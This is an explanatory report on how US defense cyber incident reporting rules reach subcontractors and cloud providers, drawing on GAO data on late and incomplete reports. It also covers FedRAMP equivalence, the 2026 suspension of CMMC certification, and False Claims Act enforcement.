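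Tier 1 means the companies that deal directly with the contractor under review. Many contractors are never reviewed themselves. The normal threshold for a review is $25 million in sales to the government, but the agency was using $50 million in early 2024, according to the Public Contracting Institute (2024). Commercial sales and competitively awarded fixed-price contracts generally don't count toward the total. In the example, a review of the shipbuilder would cover only its procedures for the pump company. The pump company is probably too small to be reviewed, so reviewers would never learn whether it had passed the clause to the machine shop.

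The Department of Defense's figures do not show how often the clause reaches lower tiers. In 2016 the department estimated that the rule would affect 12,000 small prime contractors, but said it could not accurately estimate the number of small subcontractors. It had no system to track when covered defense information passed to them, and it could not have counted them without requiring prime contractors to supply more information.

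The 2026 Federal Register notice *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information, Cyber Incident Reporting, and Cloud Computing* estimates that 1,971 companies will submit about 16,200 responses a year. That total combines several requirements, including some for cloud services, and is not a count of subcontractors or incidents.

The Senate's inquiry into Transportation Command led one prime contractor to discover contract documents on networks it had not been monitoring, so a closer look might find similar problems.

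An auditor would learn more by following a few controlled drawings from company to company, checking at every step whether the clause went with them, than by counting the subcontracts that contain the clause. Some companies have the clause in their contracts but handle no protected information, so it requires nothing of them. Others hold protected drawings under contracts that leave the clause out.

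## How does the reporting duty reach cloud providers?

A controlled drawing can also end up with a company that makes nothing for the military. Suppose the pump company moves its drawings to an online storage service. The provider now holds covered defense information, but it sells the same storage to thousands of other customers and probably doesn't know what the pump company has uploaded. The defense clause requires the pump company to hold the provider to certain terms. When the Department of Defense buys cloud services itself, a separate clause, DFARS 252.239-7010, puts a reporting duty in the department's contract.

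### When a contractor uses an outside cloud

Paragraph (b)(2)(ii)(D) of the Department of Defense's clause applies to a contractor that intends to use an external cloud provider to store, process or transmit covered defense information. The contractor must "require and ensure" that the provider meets security requirements equivalent to the FedRAMP Moderate baseline and complies with paragraphs (c) to (g), which cover reporting, evidence and investigations.

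The pump company can "require" all this in its agreement with the provider. To "ensure" it, the company presumably also has to check that the provider complies.

Controlled information stays controlled when a company encrypts it, according to the Department of War's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Program (CMMC) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The storage provider therefore needs FedRAMP Moderate equivalence even if the company encrypts the drawings before uploading them and the provider can't read the files.

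The pump company may also hire an IT firm to run its cloud account. If the pump company holds the license, the IT firm does not count as a cloud provider, even if it resold the service. But if the IT firm has its own contract with the cloud company and modifies the basic service, it may count as a provider and have to meet the same requirements. An integrator that runs a modified AI service on someone else's cloud could also count as a provider for this reason.

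### Why the provider is not a subcontractor

A commenter asked the Department of Defense to confirm that contractors need not put the defense clause in their agreements with cloud providers and are not responsible for the providers' compliance. In the notice announcing the final rule, *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2016), the department agreed that the flowdown paragraph does not apply to an outside cloud provider in this situation, but said the prime contractor must make sure the provider meets the cloud paragraph's requirements.

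The storage provider therefore never has to accept the defense clause. It owes the pump company only what it agreed to in their service agreement, but the pump company is still responsible to its own customer for full compliance with the clause. If the provider fails to preserve evidence after a break-in, the pump company has broken its subcontract and can recover damages from the provider only if the service agreement covered the failure.

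This probably suits large providers better than flowdown would. A subcontractor must accept the clause word for word, while a cloud provider can use its own wording and procedures as long as they produce the required result. The provider can write one set of terms for every defense contractor that buys the service.

If the provider's standard terms don't commit it to reporting incidents, the pump company can't meet its obligation by signing them. It has to negotiate an addendum, buy a version of the service with suitable terms, or keep covered defense information somewhere else. A small manufacturer has little chance of persuading a large cloud company to change its terms, so it will usually have to choose one of the last two options.

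Vendors disagree about how much a contractor needs beyond the provider's FedRAMP status. Amazon Web Services (AWS) says in *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS) 252.204-7012, -7019, -7020 & -7021* that paragraphs (c) to (g) "map directly to security controls on the FedRAMP Moderate baseline," which would mean that an authorized service already satisfies them. Summit 7's *FedRAMP Memo* argues that these paragraphs rule out many common commercial services, because their providers won't agree to the department's terms on data retention, investigations and reporting. Both companies have a commercial interest in the question, since AWS sells cloud services and Summit 7 offers to help contractors adopt Microsoft's government services.

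The wording of the clause supports the more cautious reading, because it lists the reporting paragraphs separately from the security baseline. In 2016 the department also described reporting, evidence preservation and system access as "distinct requirements" from adequate security. A contractor should therefore get the provider's commitment to these requirements in writing. The defense contractor MORSECORP has since paid to settle a federal case that partly concerned its email provider.

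### What counts as equivalent

The White House budget office established the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) in December 2011 to help agencies adopt cloud services safely, according to *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (2024), a memorandum Young wrote as the office's director. An assessor tests a service against a standard list of security controls, and agencies can reuse the result instead of each repeating the tests.

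The Moderate baseline lists the security controls required of cloud services that handle government data not meant for the public. By AWS's count, it contains 325 controls, compared with 110 in NIST SP 800-171, the standard for contractors' own systems. The pump company's storage provider therefore has to meet many more controls than the pump company does.

The 2016 rule required "equivalent" security without defining the term. For years, contractors' only guidance on how to show equivalence was an informal set of frequently asked questions. The department replaced that guidance with a memorandum dated December 21, 2023, and published on January 2, 2024. The memorandum's evidence standards far exceed the earlier ones, according to JD Supra's *DOD Issues Memo on FedRAMP Requirements for Defense Contractors*.

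Under the memorandum, a service qualifies if it has a FedRAMP authorization at the Moderate or High level. Otherwise, an outside assessor that FedRAMP recognizes must confirm that the service meets every control in the Moderate baseline, as Crowell & Moring's *No Longer Cloudy* (2024) explains. The provider must fix any problems before it can pass, rather than list them to fix later, and the assessor must check its compliance again every year.

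An unauthorized provider may therefore face a stricter test than an authorized one. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2023) recommended that FedRAMP's board require commercial providers to fix all vulnerabilities or document why the remaining risk was low, presumably because some authorized services had unfixed vulnerabilities. It also recommended that the Army, Navy and Air Force reconsider their approvals of all five cloud systems it reviewed, which suggests that an authorization is weaker evidence of security than the memorandum assumes.

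The provider must supply what the memorandum calls a body of evidence. Summit 7 reproduces the list, which consists mainly of four documents:

- a security plan describing how the service meets each control, with an inventory of its systems and an incident response plan
- the assessor's plan for testing the service
- the assessor's report, with results from vulnerability scans and simulated attacks
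- a record of corrective actions and the provider's strategy for continuous monitoring

Microsoft has used this route for Office 365 GCC High, its office software for customers with strict government requirements. In *Got a FedRAMP Equivalency Body of Evidence?*, an employee writing as carleysalmon (2024) told contractors how to request the evidence. FedRAMP authorized the product on December 26, 2024, almost a year after the department published the memorandum.

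### Who checks, and who answers for a failure

The assessor does the technical work, but the contractor has to validate the evidence and approve the service for its own use. The Defense Contract Management Agency's cybersecurity assessment center also reviews the evidence, according to ExecutiveGov (2024). The pump company is unlikely to employ anyone who could find a mistake in an assessor's report on a large cloud service, so its approval probably adds little protection. The approval does establish who is responsible if the assessor got something wrong.

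The memorandum also makes the contractor responsible for reporting if an intruder compromises the cloud service. The contractor must confirm that the provider has an incident response plan, and make sure the provider follows it and can notify the contractor of incidents.

This is hard to reconcile with the department's earlier position. In 2016 a commenter suggested that a provider should only have to tell the contractor about an incident, and the contractor would report it. The department replied that the provider must also comply with paragraphs (c) to (g), which include the reporting requirement. The clause still requires this. One way to reconcile the two positions is for the provider to notify the contractor, preserve the evidence and cooperate with investigators while the contractor files the report.

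The division of work matters because of the 72-hour deadline. Suppose the storage provider discovers a break-in on Monday and tells the pump company on Friday. The pump company could argue that its 72 hours began on Friday, when it learned of the incident. But it also promised to ensure that the provider complied with paragraph (c), and the provider knew of the break-in on Monday. The safest agreement would require the provider to notify the pump company within hours of discovering an incident.

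Under the Department of War's guidance, the memorandum still defined equivalence in July 2026. That month, the department suspended the next phase of its certification program for contractors' own systems, which would have added more outside assessments. In its July deviation, the department told contracting officers to work with military offices to remove or revise the program's requirements, but it still allowed self-assessments. It did not change the cloud paragraph. The pump company can therefore generally assess its own file server, but if it moves the drawings to a cloud service that lacks an authorization, an outsider must examine that service every year.

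### When the department buys the service

Clause 252.239-7010 applies when a contractor uses cloud computing to provide information technology services under a defense contract. It covers both cloud companies that sell directly to the Department of War and integrators that build systems for the department on another company's cloud. The current text is in the department's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 39*, which took effect on February 1, 2026.

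Clause 252.239-7010 requires the contractor to report "all cyber incidents that are related to the cloud computing service" it provides under the contract, whether or not the service holds covered defense information. Reports go to the same website as under the defense clause, and the contractor must preserve evidence for the same 90 days. Unlike the defense clause, 252.239-7010 has no 72-hour deadline.

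The department does use flowdown for cloud services. The contractor must include the clause in every subcontract that involves or may involve them, even a purely commercial one. A cloud company that serves the integrator under such a subcontract must itself accept the reporting duty.

In 2016, cloud companies objected that the reporting trigger was too broad. Those that rent out computing power often can't see what their customers store, and their contracts commonly forbid them to look at it or show it to anyone else. One commenter wanted providers to report only an actual or reasonably suspected disclosure of customer data. Another proposed that providers tell the customer, who knows what the data is and could decide whether to tell the government.

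The Department of Defense rejected both ideas. An incident on shared infrastructure could harm the department's data or undermine the provider's security accreditation, so the provider must report it. If a provider acting as prime contractor can't tell what data a breach affected, the breach counts as a cyber incident, so the provider can't avoid reporting it by saying it doesn't know what its customers store.

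The department acknowledged that providers might have to change their commercial terms of service to make these reports. Its general policy is to buy cloud services on commercial terms. Contracting officers attach the provider's terms to the contract, but must first check that the terms are consistent with federal law and the department's needs. The department is a large enough customer to insist on changes that the pump company could not obtain.

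It also kept its inspection requirement, even though one commenter said that infrastructure providers let only accredited FedRAMP assessors and law enforcement into their data centers. The clause gives the government physical access to any contractor facility that holds government data, for audits, investigations and similar purposes authorized by law.

A provider normally also needs a provisional authorization from the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the department's networks, before a contracting officer can award the contract. The department's chief information officer can waive this requirement. A private service that runs inside government facilities can get its authorization after the award, but must have it before the department starts using the service.

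The trigger in 252.239-7010 would cover some AI incidents that the defense clause does not. If a model developer hosted its model for the department under this clause, it would have to report a break-in at the hosting service even if the intruder took only the model. It might not have to report the theft of the same model from a separate research cluster, because the theft may not be related to the service under the contract. The clause uses the same definition of a cyber incident as the defense clause, so it also leaves out harmful answers from a model.

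### FedRAMP's own incident rules

FedRAMP separately requires providers to report incidents. Its older procedures cover any suspected or confirmed event that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the service. The provider must notify FedRAMP, its agency customers and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency within one hour, according to FedRAMP.

As written, this is much stricter than the defense clause, but FedRAMP admitted in its April 2026 *RFC-0031 Updated Incident Communications Procedures* that most certified providers "rarely notify FedRAMP of an incident." It gave no figures, and some providers may have had few incidents. But FedRAMP blamed the rules, which it called broad and often unclear, and said nobody had consistently followed or enforced them. TRANSCOM's clause had produced very few reports for some of the same reasons.

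The April proposal narrowed the rules. Providers would announce outages on public status pages and send reports only for incidents that affected, or were likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. The deadline would depend on the likely harm and the service's certification level. A provider at the highest level would have 15 minutes to report an incident that could be catastrophic for more than one agency. At the Moderate level, deadlines would range from one hour to one business day.

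These deadlines would start when the provider finished evaluating the incident, whereas the 72 hours in the defense clause start at discovery. A slow evaluation could therefore delay even a 15-minute report, although the provider would have to evaluate the incident "promptly." Under a May preview, FedRAMP's *Incident Communications Procedures*, a provider that did not promptly estimate an incident's severity would have to treat it as the most serious category, which gave providers a reason to hurry. An AI reporting rule could do the same, since the developer will often be unsure at first how serious an incident is.

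In June FedRAMP said it would also stop using terms that agencies and private companies understand differently. The final rules, part of the wider Consolidated Rules for 2026, cut the deadline for some incidents to as little as 15 minutes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

Many cloud providers don't have to follow FedRAMP's new incident rules yet. The rules have applied since July 4, 2026, to new certifications under 20x, a process FedRAMP launched in 2025. According to FedRAMP's *Incident Evaluation and Communication*, they will apply to existing 20x certifications and to the older process, Rev5, from January 1, 2027, but Rev5 providers will have a grace period until June 1. Evidence that the new rules produce more reports is therefore unlikely before the second half of 2027.

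Even if FedRAMP's rules work, the reports may not reach defense contractors. The rules have providers notify the program and their government customers, but the pump company is a private customer. If an intruder broke into the storage service, the provider could notify every affected agency on time without telling the pump company. It is also unclear whether a drawing uploaded by a private company counts as federal customer data. The pump company therefore still needs a contractual right to be notified.

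### What certification achieved

The arrangement lets the department reach suppliers that would probably never negotiate with each defense contractor. A large cloud company can complete one assessment and use the result to sell to many agencies and contractors. AWS tells contractors that the most reliable way to satisfy the cloud paragraph is to choose a service from FedRAMP's list of authorized providers. The pump company can check that list in a few minutes, but it might never find out whether a machine shop two tiers below it had accepted the defense clause.

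Certification works better for security than for reporting. An assessor can test a login system or confirm that an incident response plan exists, but can't confirm in advance that the provider will follow the plan when a report would embarrass it. FedRAMP's providers, for example, passed demanding assessments, but most still rarely reported incidents. The new rules would let FedRAMP demand corrective action from a provider that has not set up proper reporting procedures, and eventually revoke its certification. Revocation is a serious threat to a company with many government customers, but agencies that depend on the service may not want FedRAMP to carry it out.

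The department also depends on FedRAMP, which it doesn't control and which is changing. FedRAMP now issues "certifications" in Classes A to D (FedRAMP, 2026) instead of authorizations at the Low, Moderate and High levels. It will stop accepting Rev5 applications on June 11, 2027, and plans to retire existing Rev5 authorizations by the end of 2028, according to Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change*. It is also retiring the security plans and corrective-action records that the department's memorandum requires as evidence of equivalence. Class C corresponds to the old Moderate level, so the department could presumably accept it instead. But the defense clause still refers to the Moderate baseline, and the department's July guidance still relies on the 2023 memorandum. The department will probably have to update both before FedRAMP retires the old documents.

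Certification would cover the security of the cloud service through which customers use an AI model, but not whether the model behaves safely or whether its developer discloses dangerous behavior found in testing. An AI reporting rule could make certification conditional on disclosing that behavior. The rule would then reach developers that offer their own certified services, but perhaps not those that sell their models only through another company's platform, because that company would hold the certificate.

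## How complete and timely are the reports?

Between September 2015 and the end of 2021, about half of contractors' mandatory incident reports reached DC3 late. More than half did not make clear whether the attack had succeeded. Both estimates come from *DOD Cybersecurity* (2022), a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

### How GAO measured lateness

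GAO started with the 1,575 mandatory reports that DC3 had received since contractors began filing under the 2015 rule. Some were follow-ups, so GAO grouped reports about the same event, which left 1,443 incidents. It then drew a random sample of 168, with each year represented in proportion to its number of incidents. Estimates from this sample have a margin of error of up to 8 percentage points. DC3 also received 4,371 voluntary reports in those years, which GAO counted but did not sample.

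For each incident, GAO compared the date of discovery with the date of the company's first report. An estimated 51 percent of the reports arrived more than four days after discovery, and 20 percent arrived more than 20 days after.

GAO used four days as its test, although the clause allows only three, because it could not determine the hour of discovery or of the report. Suppose two companies each discover an incident at 9 a.m. on Monday. One reports at 8 a.m. on Thursday, which is on time, and the other at 5 p.m. that day, which is eight hours late. The dates are three days apart in both cases, so GAO could not tell from them which report was late.

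GAO allowed an extra day, so it did not count a report dated four days after discovery as late. Such a report has missed the deadline even if the company found the intruder just before midnight. The true share of late reports was therefore probably higher than 51 percent.

Companies also supply the discovery date themselves. DC3 officials told GAO that some companies don't treat an incident as discovered until an internal review confirms it, which can delay the report by several weeks. If such a company enters the confirmation date on the form, its report appears to be on time in GAO's data.

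DC3 has no authority to enforce the deadline. That job belongs to the contracting officer for each contract.

### What the reports left out

GAO asked DC3 which fields on the form mattered most to its work, and checked four of them.

| Field | Estimated share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Successful compromise 36%, failed attempt 9%, unknown 55% |
| Effect on covered defense information | Yes 57%, no 22%, unknown 21% |
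| Military programs, platforms or systems involved | Identified 60%, none 20%, missing or unclear 20% |
| Contract details or a government contact | Provided 87%, missing 13% |

A company that answered "unknown" on the third day may have complied fully. But when a company had filed several reports on an incident, GAO used the latest one, so if GAO recorded an outcome as unknown, the company had never reported what it was.

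Most companies filed only one report per incident. GAO estimated that only 11 percent of the reports had follow-ups, which fits the totals, since 1,575 reports on 1,443 incidents could include at most 132 follow-ups. DC3's analysts also contact companies for more details, and some of what they learned may not appear on the forms. The officials said this work takes a lot of staff time and that companies sometimes don't reply.

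Roughly one incident in eight is reported without contract details or a contact, so DC3 can't tell from the form which contracting officers to alert.

According to DC3 officials, companies can't realistically gather everything the form requires in three days every time. Seven contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Booz Allen Hamilton, told GAO that three days was reasonable for an initial report but that little is known by then. DC3 had recruited all seven from its voluntary information-sharing program, so they are probably more willing to report than the average supplier.

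The officials generally valued complete information over speed, presumably because DC3 uses the reports to work out how attackers get in and to warn other companies, and a prompt report with many unknowns helps with neither. They made an exception for incidents that impair a contractor's ability to support the military. If a shipping line can't load its vessels, the department needs to know immediately, even if the cause is still unknown.

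The clause sets the same deadline for both situations but none for follow-on reports. *Securing the Defense Ecosystem*, a 2026 presentation by Terry Kalka, who heads the DC3 unit that handles the reports, describes follow-on reports only as "strongly encouraged." A two-stage rule for AI incidents would set a second deadline for the fuller report.

### The department's own records

The same GAO study also examined the Defense Department's own networks, where internal security teams recorded 12,077 incidents from 2015 through 2021. Ninety-one percent of their reports lacked a discovery date, and 68 percent did not identify how the attack arrived. These percentages don't describe contractors' reports, because the internal teams used a different database and had a deadline of 6 to 24 hours.

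Department policy called for 46 pieces of information about each incident, but the database required only 13. Two of the teams, which together entered 69 percent of the incidents, waited until they had resolved an incident before entering any information about it. These teams had no contracts to lose, so fear of losing business is unlikely to be the only reason that contractors' reports are late and incomplete. Collecting facts during an emergency is also hard, and people tend to leave optional fields blank.

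### What happens to a report

DC3 posts every mandatory report on the military's secret-level network and sends a copy to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees companies with security clearances. For the most serious incidents, it must also alert senior officials within three business days. Such incidents include a significant loss of sensitive information or of service members' personal data, and any attack that uses a new technique. GAO found that DC3 followed this process.

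The department can also ask for the evidence that contractors must preserve. It received this evidence 56 times in fiscal 2024, or roughly once for every nine incident reports at recent reporting rates.

DC3 then turns what it learns into anonymized warnings. DC3's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) counts 1,296 of these warnings for the year and 170,503 indicators, or technical traces of attacks. It is unclear how much of this came from mandatory reports. According to Kalka, DC3 also draws on voluntary reports, government sources, public research and the monitoring services it runs for contractors.

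Most contractors don't receive these warnings directly. DC3 sends them to the roughly 1,300 companies in its voluntary program. About 80,000 are eligible to join, according to DoD's *Supporting Statement* for the program's reporting form. Unless the pump company from the earlier examples had joined, it could give DC3 a full account of its break-in and still miss a warning about the same intruder's next campaign.

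GAO found a more basic failure inside the government, which did not share some of its own records of contractors' incidents. Some contractors connect directly to the department's network, and its internal security teams monitor those connections. When a team found an incident on one of them, it recorded the incident in the department's own database, but neither DC3 nor the counterintelligence agency received the information. DC3 officials did not know that the teams were recording contractors' incidents there, so they couldn't tell GAO whether the records would be useful. Eight years earlier, the TRANSCOM inquiry had criticized agencies for failing to share what they knew about break-ins at contractors.

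### What has changed since 2022

GAO made six recommendations, and the department agreed with all of them. GAO has since closed four as implemented. The two still open concern the department's own incidents, and the department had planned to finish that work in June 2025.

One of the closed recommendations dealt with the sharing failure. DC3 now briefs other agencies on mandatory reports twice a week, at meetings that include Cyber Command, the National Security Agency and law enforcement. Since July 2024 it has also notified Cyber Command's duty officers of high-profile incidents. Both changes improve what DC3 sends to others, but the gap GAO had found was in what the security teams sent to DC3. GAO noted that the agencies had started work on sharing in both directions, but its examples don't show that the teams' records now reach DC3.

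GAO also closed its recommendation on complete and timely reporting. The department had begun briefing contractors in May 2023 on the importance of reporting, and it was offering eligible companies free security services that block attacks. GAO reasoned that by preventing incidents, these services would leave contractors with less to report. The services may well be useful, but they don't directly address late reports, and GAO cited no new figures on lateness or completeness.

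The department has not fixed the wording either. DC3 officials told GAO that the clause's definitions of a cyber incident and of discovery might not be explicit enough, and that both DC3 and contractors would benefit from an update. The 2026 rewrite of the procurement rules did not update them. The 51 percent estimate therefore remains the best available, although the most recent reports behind it are now almost five years old.

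### How many reports arrive each year

DC3's annual report doesn't give the number of incident reports it receives. The best figures come from paperwork filings, in which federal agencies must periodically estimate how much time the public spends meeting their information requirements. The Federal Register (2026) notice estimates about 16,200 responses a year, averaging only 0.42 hours each, but these figures cover three related provisions as well as the defense clause.

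Very few of those responses are incident reports. DoD's *Supporting Statement* for the notice breaks down the total, which it puts at 16,233:

| Type of filing | Responses a year |
|---|---|
| Bidders' statements on whether they expect to use cloud computing | 15,648 |
| Incident reports under the defense clause | 518 |
| Incident reports under the cloud services clause | 27 |
| Other filings, such as requests to vary from the security standard | 40 |

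The cloud statements make up 96 percent of the total. The department estimated their number by multiplying an average of 3,912 contracts a year by an assumed four bidders per contract. The cloud statements also bring down the average time, because each takes a bidder about 15 minutes, while the department allows five hours for an incident report under the defense clause.

The figure of 518 is more reliable because it is based on the reports contractors actually submitted in fiscal 2025. DoD's *Supporting Statement* (2022) put the number at 580 a year, up from 200 in the previous estimate. GAO's total for 2015 to 2021 works out to about 250 a year. Contractors now seem to file about twice as many reports as they did on average in those years, though perhaps slightly fewer than in 2022.

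Estimates that don't use actual filings can be very wrong. The Federal Register (2022) notice predicted 42,500 voluntary reports a year by assuming each of 8,500 eligible companies would file five. When the department switched to actual figures for 2021 to 2023, its estimate fell to 111 companies filing 555 reports. Its 2015 forecast of about 60,000 responses under the interim rule deserves similar caution, and comparing it with 518 would greatly exaggerate any shortfall.

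Changes over shorter periods are hard to interpret because the numbers are so small. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, appeared in 5 percent of mandatory reports in the third quarter of 2025, according to *Third Quarter 2025 DCISE Findings*, a summary of DC3 data by the certification company Smithers. Smithers highlighted a 56 percent increase in ransomware reporting from the previous quarter. At about 130 mandatory reports a quarter, 5 percent is six or seven reports, so the increase could come from two or three more companies reporting.

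### Why the number of reports is not a compliance rate

The government can't calculate how often contractors comply because it doesn't know how many incidents they were supposed to report. Contractors filed 518 reports in fiscal 2025. The published data are consistent with their having discovered 600 reportable incidents, which would make the reporting rate 86 percent, or 5,000, which would make it about 10 percent.

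Contractors also miss some intrusions. Not reporting these doesn't breach their duty, but the government still doesn't learn about them. A rise in reports could mean more attacks, better detection or greater willingness to report, and the count alone doesn't show which.

Some companies certainly did not report everything they found. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in late 2020, Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to widely used network management software. DC3 officials told GAO that multiple defense contractors had found the code on their systems but did not report it, because they had not seen it run or take any data. The code could have been reportable anyway, like the dormant software on the machine shop's workstation. These companies may have misread the clause in good faith, as TRANSCOM's contractors had misread theirs.

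Others may be afraid to report. In 2022 a member of the public commented that more than 80,000 companies were subject to the rules but only about 2,000 were filing anything. The commenter called fear of backlash the main reason for not reporting and wanted DoD to train its officials not to punish companies that report. DoD correctly replied that most of the filings were cloud statements unrelated to incidents, but that means even fewer companies were reporting incidents. Even if each of the 580 incident reports came from a different company, fewer than one company in 100 filed one that year. DoD's only response about the fear of backlash was that it acknowledged the comment.

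One person's comment is weak evidence about motives, and many of the 80,000 companies may have had nothing to report. But the voluntary program gives some reason to suspect underreporting. Its 111 reporting companies filed about as many voluntary reports in an average year as the whole defense industry now files under the clause. The two totals don't measure the same thing, because voluntary reports include lesser events, but companies that look for problems and are willing to discuss them seem to find many.

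GAO could not check DC3's reports against the government's other records, a check Senate staff had done on a small scale for TRANSCOM. The counterintelligence agency couldn't provide accurate numbers because it was moving its data to a new system, and GAO couldn't identify all the contractor incidents in the department's own database.

GAO's sample puts an upper limit on how often contractors reported on time. About 49 percent of the incidents they reported from 2015 to 2021 reached DC3 within four days, or at most 57 percent after allowing for sampling error. Including incidents that companies discovered and should have reported, but didn't, would lower that share. If the clause required the reports that contractors filed under it, they met the deadline for little more than half of reportable incidents at best, and the true share could be far lower.

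## What happens to contractors that do not comply?

A contractor that breaks the defense clause can lose payments, lose the contract or face a fraud lawsuit. The clause sets no fine for a late report. Contracting officers and government auditors enforce the clause, but most often employees do, by suing. The best-known cases concern weak security rather than late reports.

### Contract remedies

A contracting officer can treat noncompliance as a breach of contract. In June 2022 the Defense Department's procurement office reminded officers that if a contractor failed to carry out, or make progress on, its plan to meet the security standard NIST SP 800-171, they could withhold progress payments, decline to extend the contract or terminate it. A contractor may also get a poor performance rating, which counts against it when it bids for later contracts. In serious cases an agency can debar a company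 from new federal contracts, usually for up to three years.

These remedies don't suit late reports well. If the shipbuilder from the earlier example reports a break-in five days late, the Navy could terminate the contract, but it would then have an unfinished ship. A poor rating is more proportionate, but the contracting officer would first have to notice that the report was late.

Contract remedies also stop at the prime contractor, since the government has no contract with the suppliers below it.

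### Who checks a contractor's security

The clause gave contractors until the end of 2017 to implement the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171. For the next few years, the department mostly took their word that they had done so. A company could show that it had implemented the standard by writing a security plan and listing the problems it still intended to fix.

The Defense Department's Inspector General audited nine contractors in 2019 and found weak passwords, unfixed vulnerabilities and failures to document and track security incidents. A 2022 audit of ten research contractors, including universities, found similar weaknesses. Both samples were small and nonrandom, so they don't give a failure rate for the whole industry. The auditors found that contracting officials had no process for verifying compliance, so similar problems elsewhere would probably have gone unnoticed.

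In November 2020 the department began requiring contractors to score themselves and enter the result in a government database. A company starts with 110 points and subtracts one, three or five for each requirement it hasn't met, depending on how much the gap matters. The lowest possible score is -203.

A contractor still calculates its own cybersecurity score. LOGZONE, a logistics contractor in Alabama, gave itself a perfect 110, according to the National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.'s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026). In 2024, the Defense Contract Management Agency's cybersecurity assessment center scored the company at -170.

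The center performs Medium assessments, which mainly review the contractor's documents, and High assessments, which also verify that the controls work. The 2026 rewrite of the procurement rules deleted the separate requirement to post a self-assessment, because certification had taken over that function. The clause that provides for government assessments remains and is now numbered 252.240-7997, according to JD Supra.

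### From self-assessment to certification

The department began designing the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2019 because it could not rely on contractors' own claims. CMMC adds no new duty to report incidents. It checks whether contractors have the security they promised, and makes the result a condition of winning certain contracts. The first version had five levels, which the department cut to three in 2021:

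- Level 1 covers basic contract information. The company checks itself against 15 safeguards every year.
- Level 2 covers controlled information, such as the pump drawings, and uses the 110 requirements. Depending on the contract, either the company or an accredited outside assessor checks them every three years.
- Level 3 adds further requirements for the most sensitive work, which government assessors check.

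At every level, a senior company official must also affirm each year that the company still complies. If the affirmation is false, investigators have a specific statement to examine and know who made it.

The program took years to reach contracts. The department published the rule creating it in October 2024 and the rule putting it into contracts in September 2025, according to the Federal Register (2025). Phase 1 began on November 10, 2025, and relied mainly on self-assessment. Phase 2, due a year later, would have made outside certification a common requirement in new Level 2 contracts. Existing contracts would not have changed midway.

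The 110 requirements include tracking incidents and reporting them to the right officials. As with cloud providers, an assessor can check that the pump company has procedures for this but usually can't tell whether it follows them.

### The suspension of July 2026

On July 13, 2026, the Department of War's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, suspended the move to Phase 2 and put all later milestones on hold. Byte Back (2026) describes a companion memorandum in which Michael Duffey, the under secretary for acquisition, ordered officials to remove requirements for outside and government certification from solicitations. The department told contracting officers to remove these requirements from existing contracts before the next option period or in the next scheduled administrative modification.

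The suspension left the defense clause in force, including its 72-hour deadline and cloud paragraph. Contractors must still meet the 110 requirements, and contracts can require self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2. The Department of War also kept "select government-led assessments." LOGZONE's score came from an assessment of this kind, so the department can still catch a false score, though it can examine only a small share of contractors.

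Davies gave two main reasons, cost and a shortage of assessors, which she said were "freezing critical suppliers out of the market," according to MeriTalk. *CMMC News 2026* (2026), from the compliance vendor Secureframe, lists the Small Business Administration figures that the department cited. They put the cost to a small firm at about $593,800 with outside certification and $388,600 with a self-assessment, so the outside assessment accounts for about a third of the larger figure. Much of the rest is presumably the cost of meeting and documenting requirements that the defense clause already imposed, and suspending certification doesn't remove those requirements.

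The evidence for a shortage of assessors is stronger. By March 2026 there were 103 authorized assessment companies, and they had issued 1,074 Level 2 certifications. Secureframe compares these figures with an industry of 200,000 to 300,000 organizations. That overstates the gap because many of those organizations would never need a Level 2 certificate, though tens of thousands probably would have needed one. GAO had already warned that the department had not worked out what to do if private assessors could not meet demand.

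The department gave a task force 60 days to review the program and asked companies for comments. It received more than 1,100 responses, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). This is weak evidence that the pause is justified, since companies that find a rule expensive have the most reason to respond. Davies said she wanted a more dynamic program that depended less on assessments at a single point in time. Many respondents also complained that the government marks controlled information inconsistently, which affects incident reporting too.

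Others defended the program. *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (Arrington, 2026), by a former Pentagon chief information officer, argued against loosening the standard. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors and so has an interest in keeping them, called the private-sector model "the converse of bureaucracy" but supported cutting duplicate paperwork. *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (Federal News Network, 2026) reported that by October 27 the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps to address the program's long-standing problems.

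Some prime contractors kept their own requirements. L3Harris Missile Solutions had asked affected suppliers to prove by July 30 that they were certified, and the July memorandum did not require companies to drop such demands. Lockheed Martin lets suppliers skip its separate risk survey if they have completed a Level 2 assessment, which can be a self-assessment. A supplier may therefore still need a certificate to keep a customer, even though the government no longer asks for one.

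### How the False Claims Act works

The False Claims Act lets the government recover money from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment or causes someone else to submit one. A contractor can be liable even if its product works and nobody has broken into its systems. Under the theory described in the National Law Review, a contractor's invoices become false claims if it agrees to the security requirements, represents that it complies, and then bills the government despite known deficiencies.

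"Knowingly" covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, but not honest mistakes or ordinary carelessness. The pump company would have a good defense if its owner misunderstood one of the 110 requirements after a serious attempt to apply it, but a poor one if the owner entered a score of 110 without checking anything.

The falsehood must also be material, meaning it could naturally influence the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court called this a demanding test and said that a requirement isn't material just because the government labels it so. If officials know that a contractor is violating a requirement and pay anyway, that is strong evidence that the violation didn't matter to them. Contractors can therefore argue that the department knew for years how badly the industry complied and kept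 buying. The government can reply that it knew about the industry's poor compliance in general but not that the particular company's score was false.

A company that loses must pay three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of more than $14,000 for each false claim. The loss is hard to measure when the pumps work. The government may argue that it would have paid nothing had it known the truth, while the contractor will argue that the Navy received exactly the pumps it ordered. The value of the security that the government paid for and didn't get is somewhere in between, and most companies settle before a court has to determine it.

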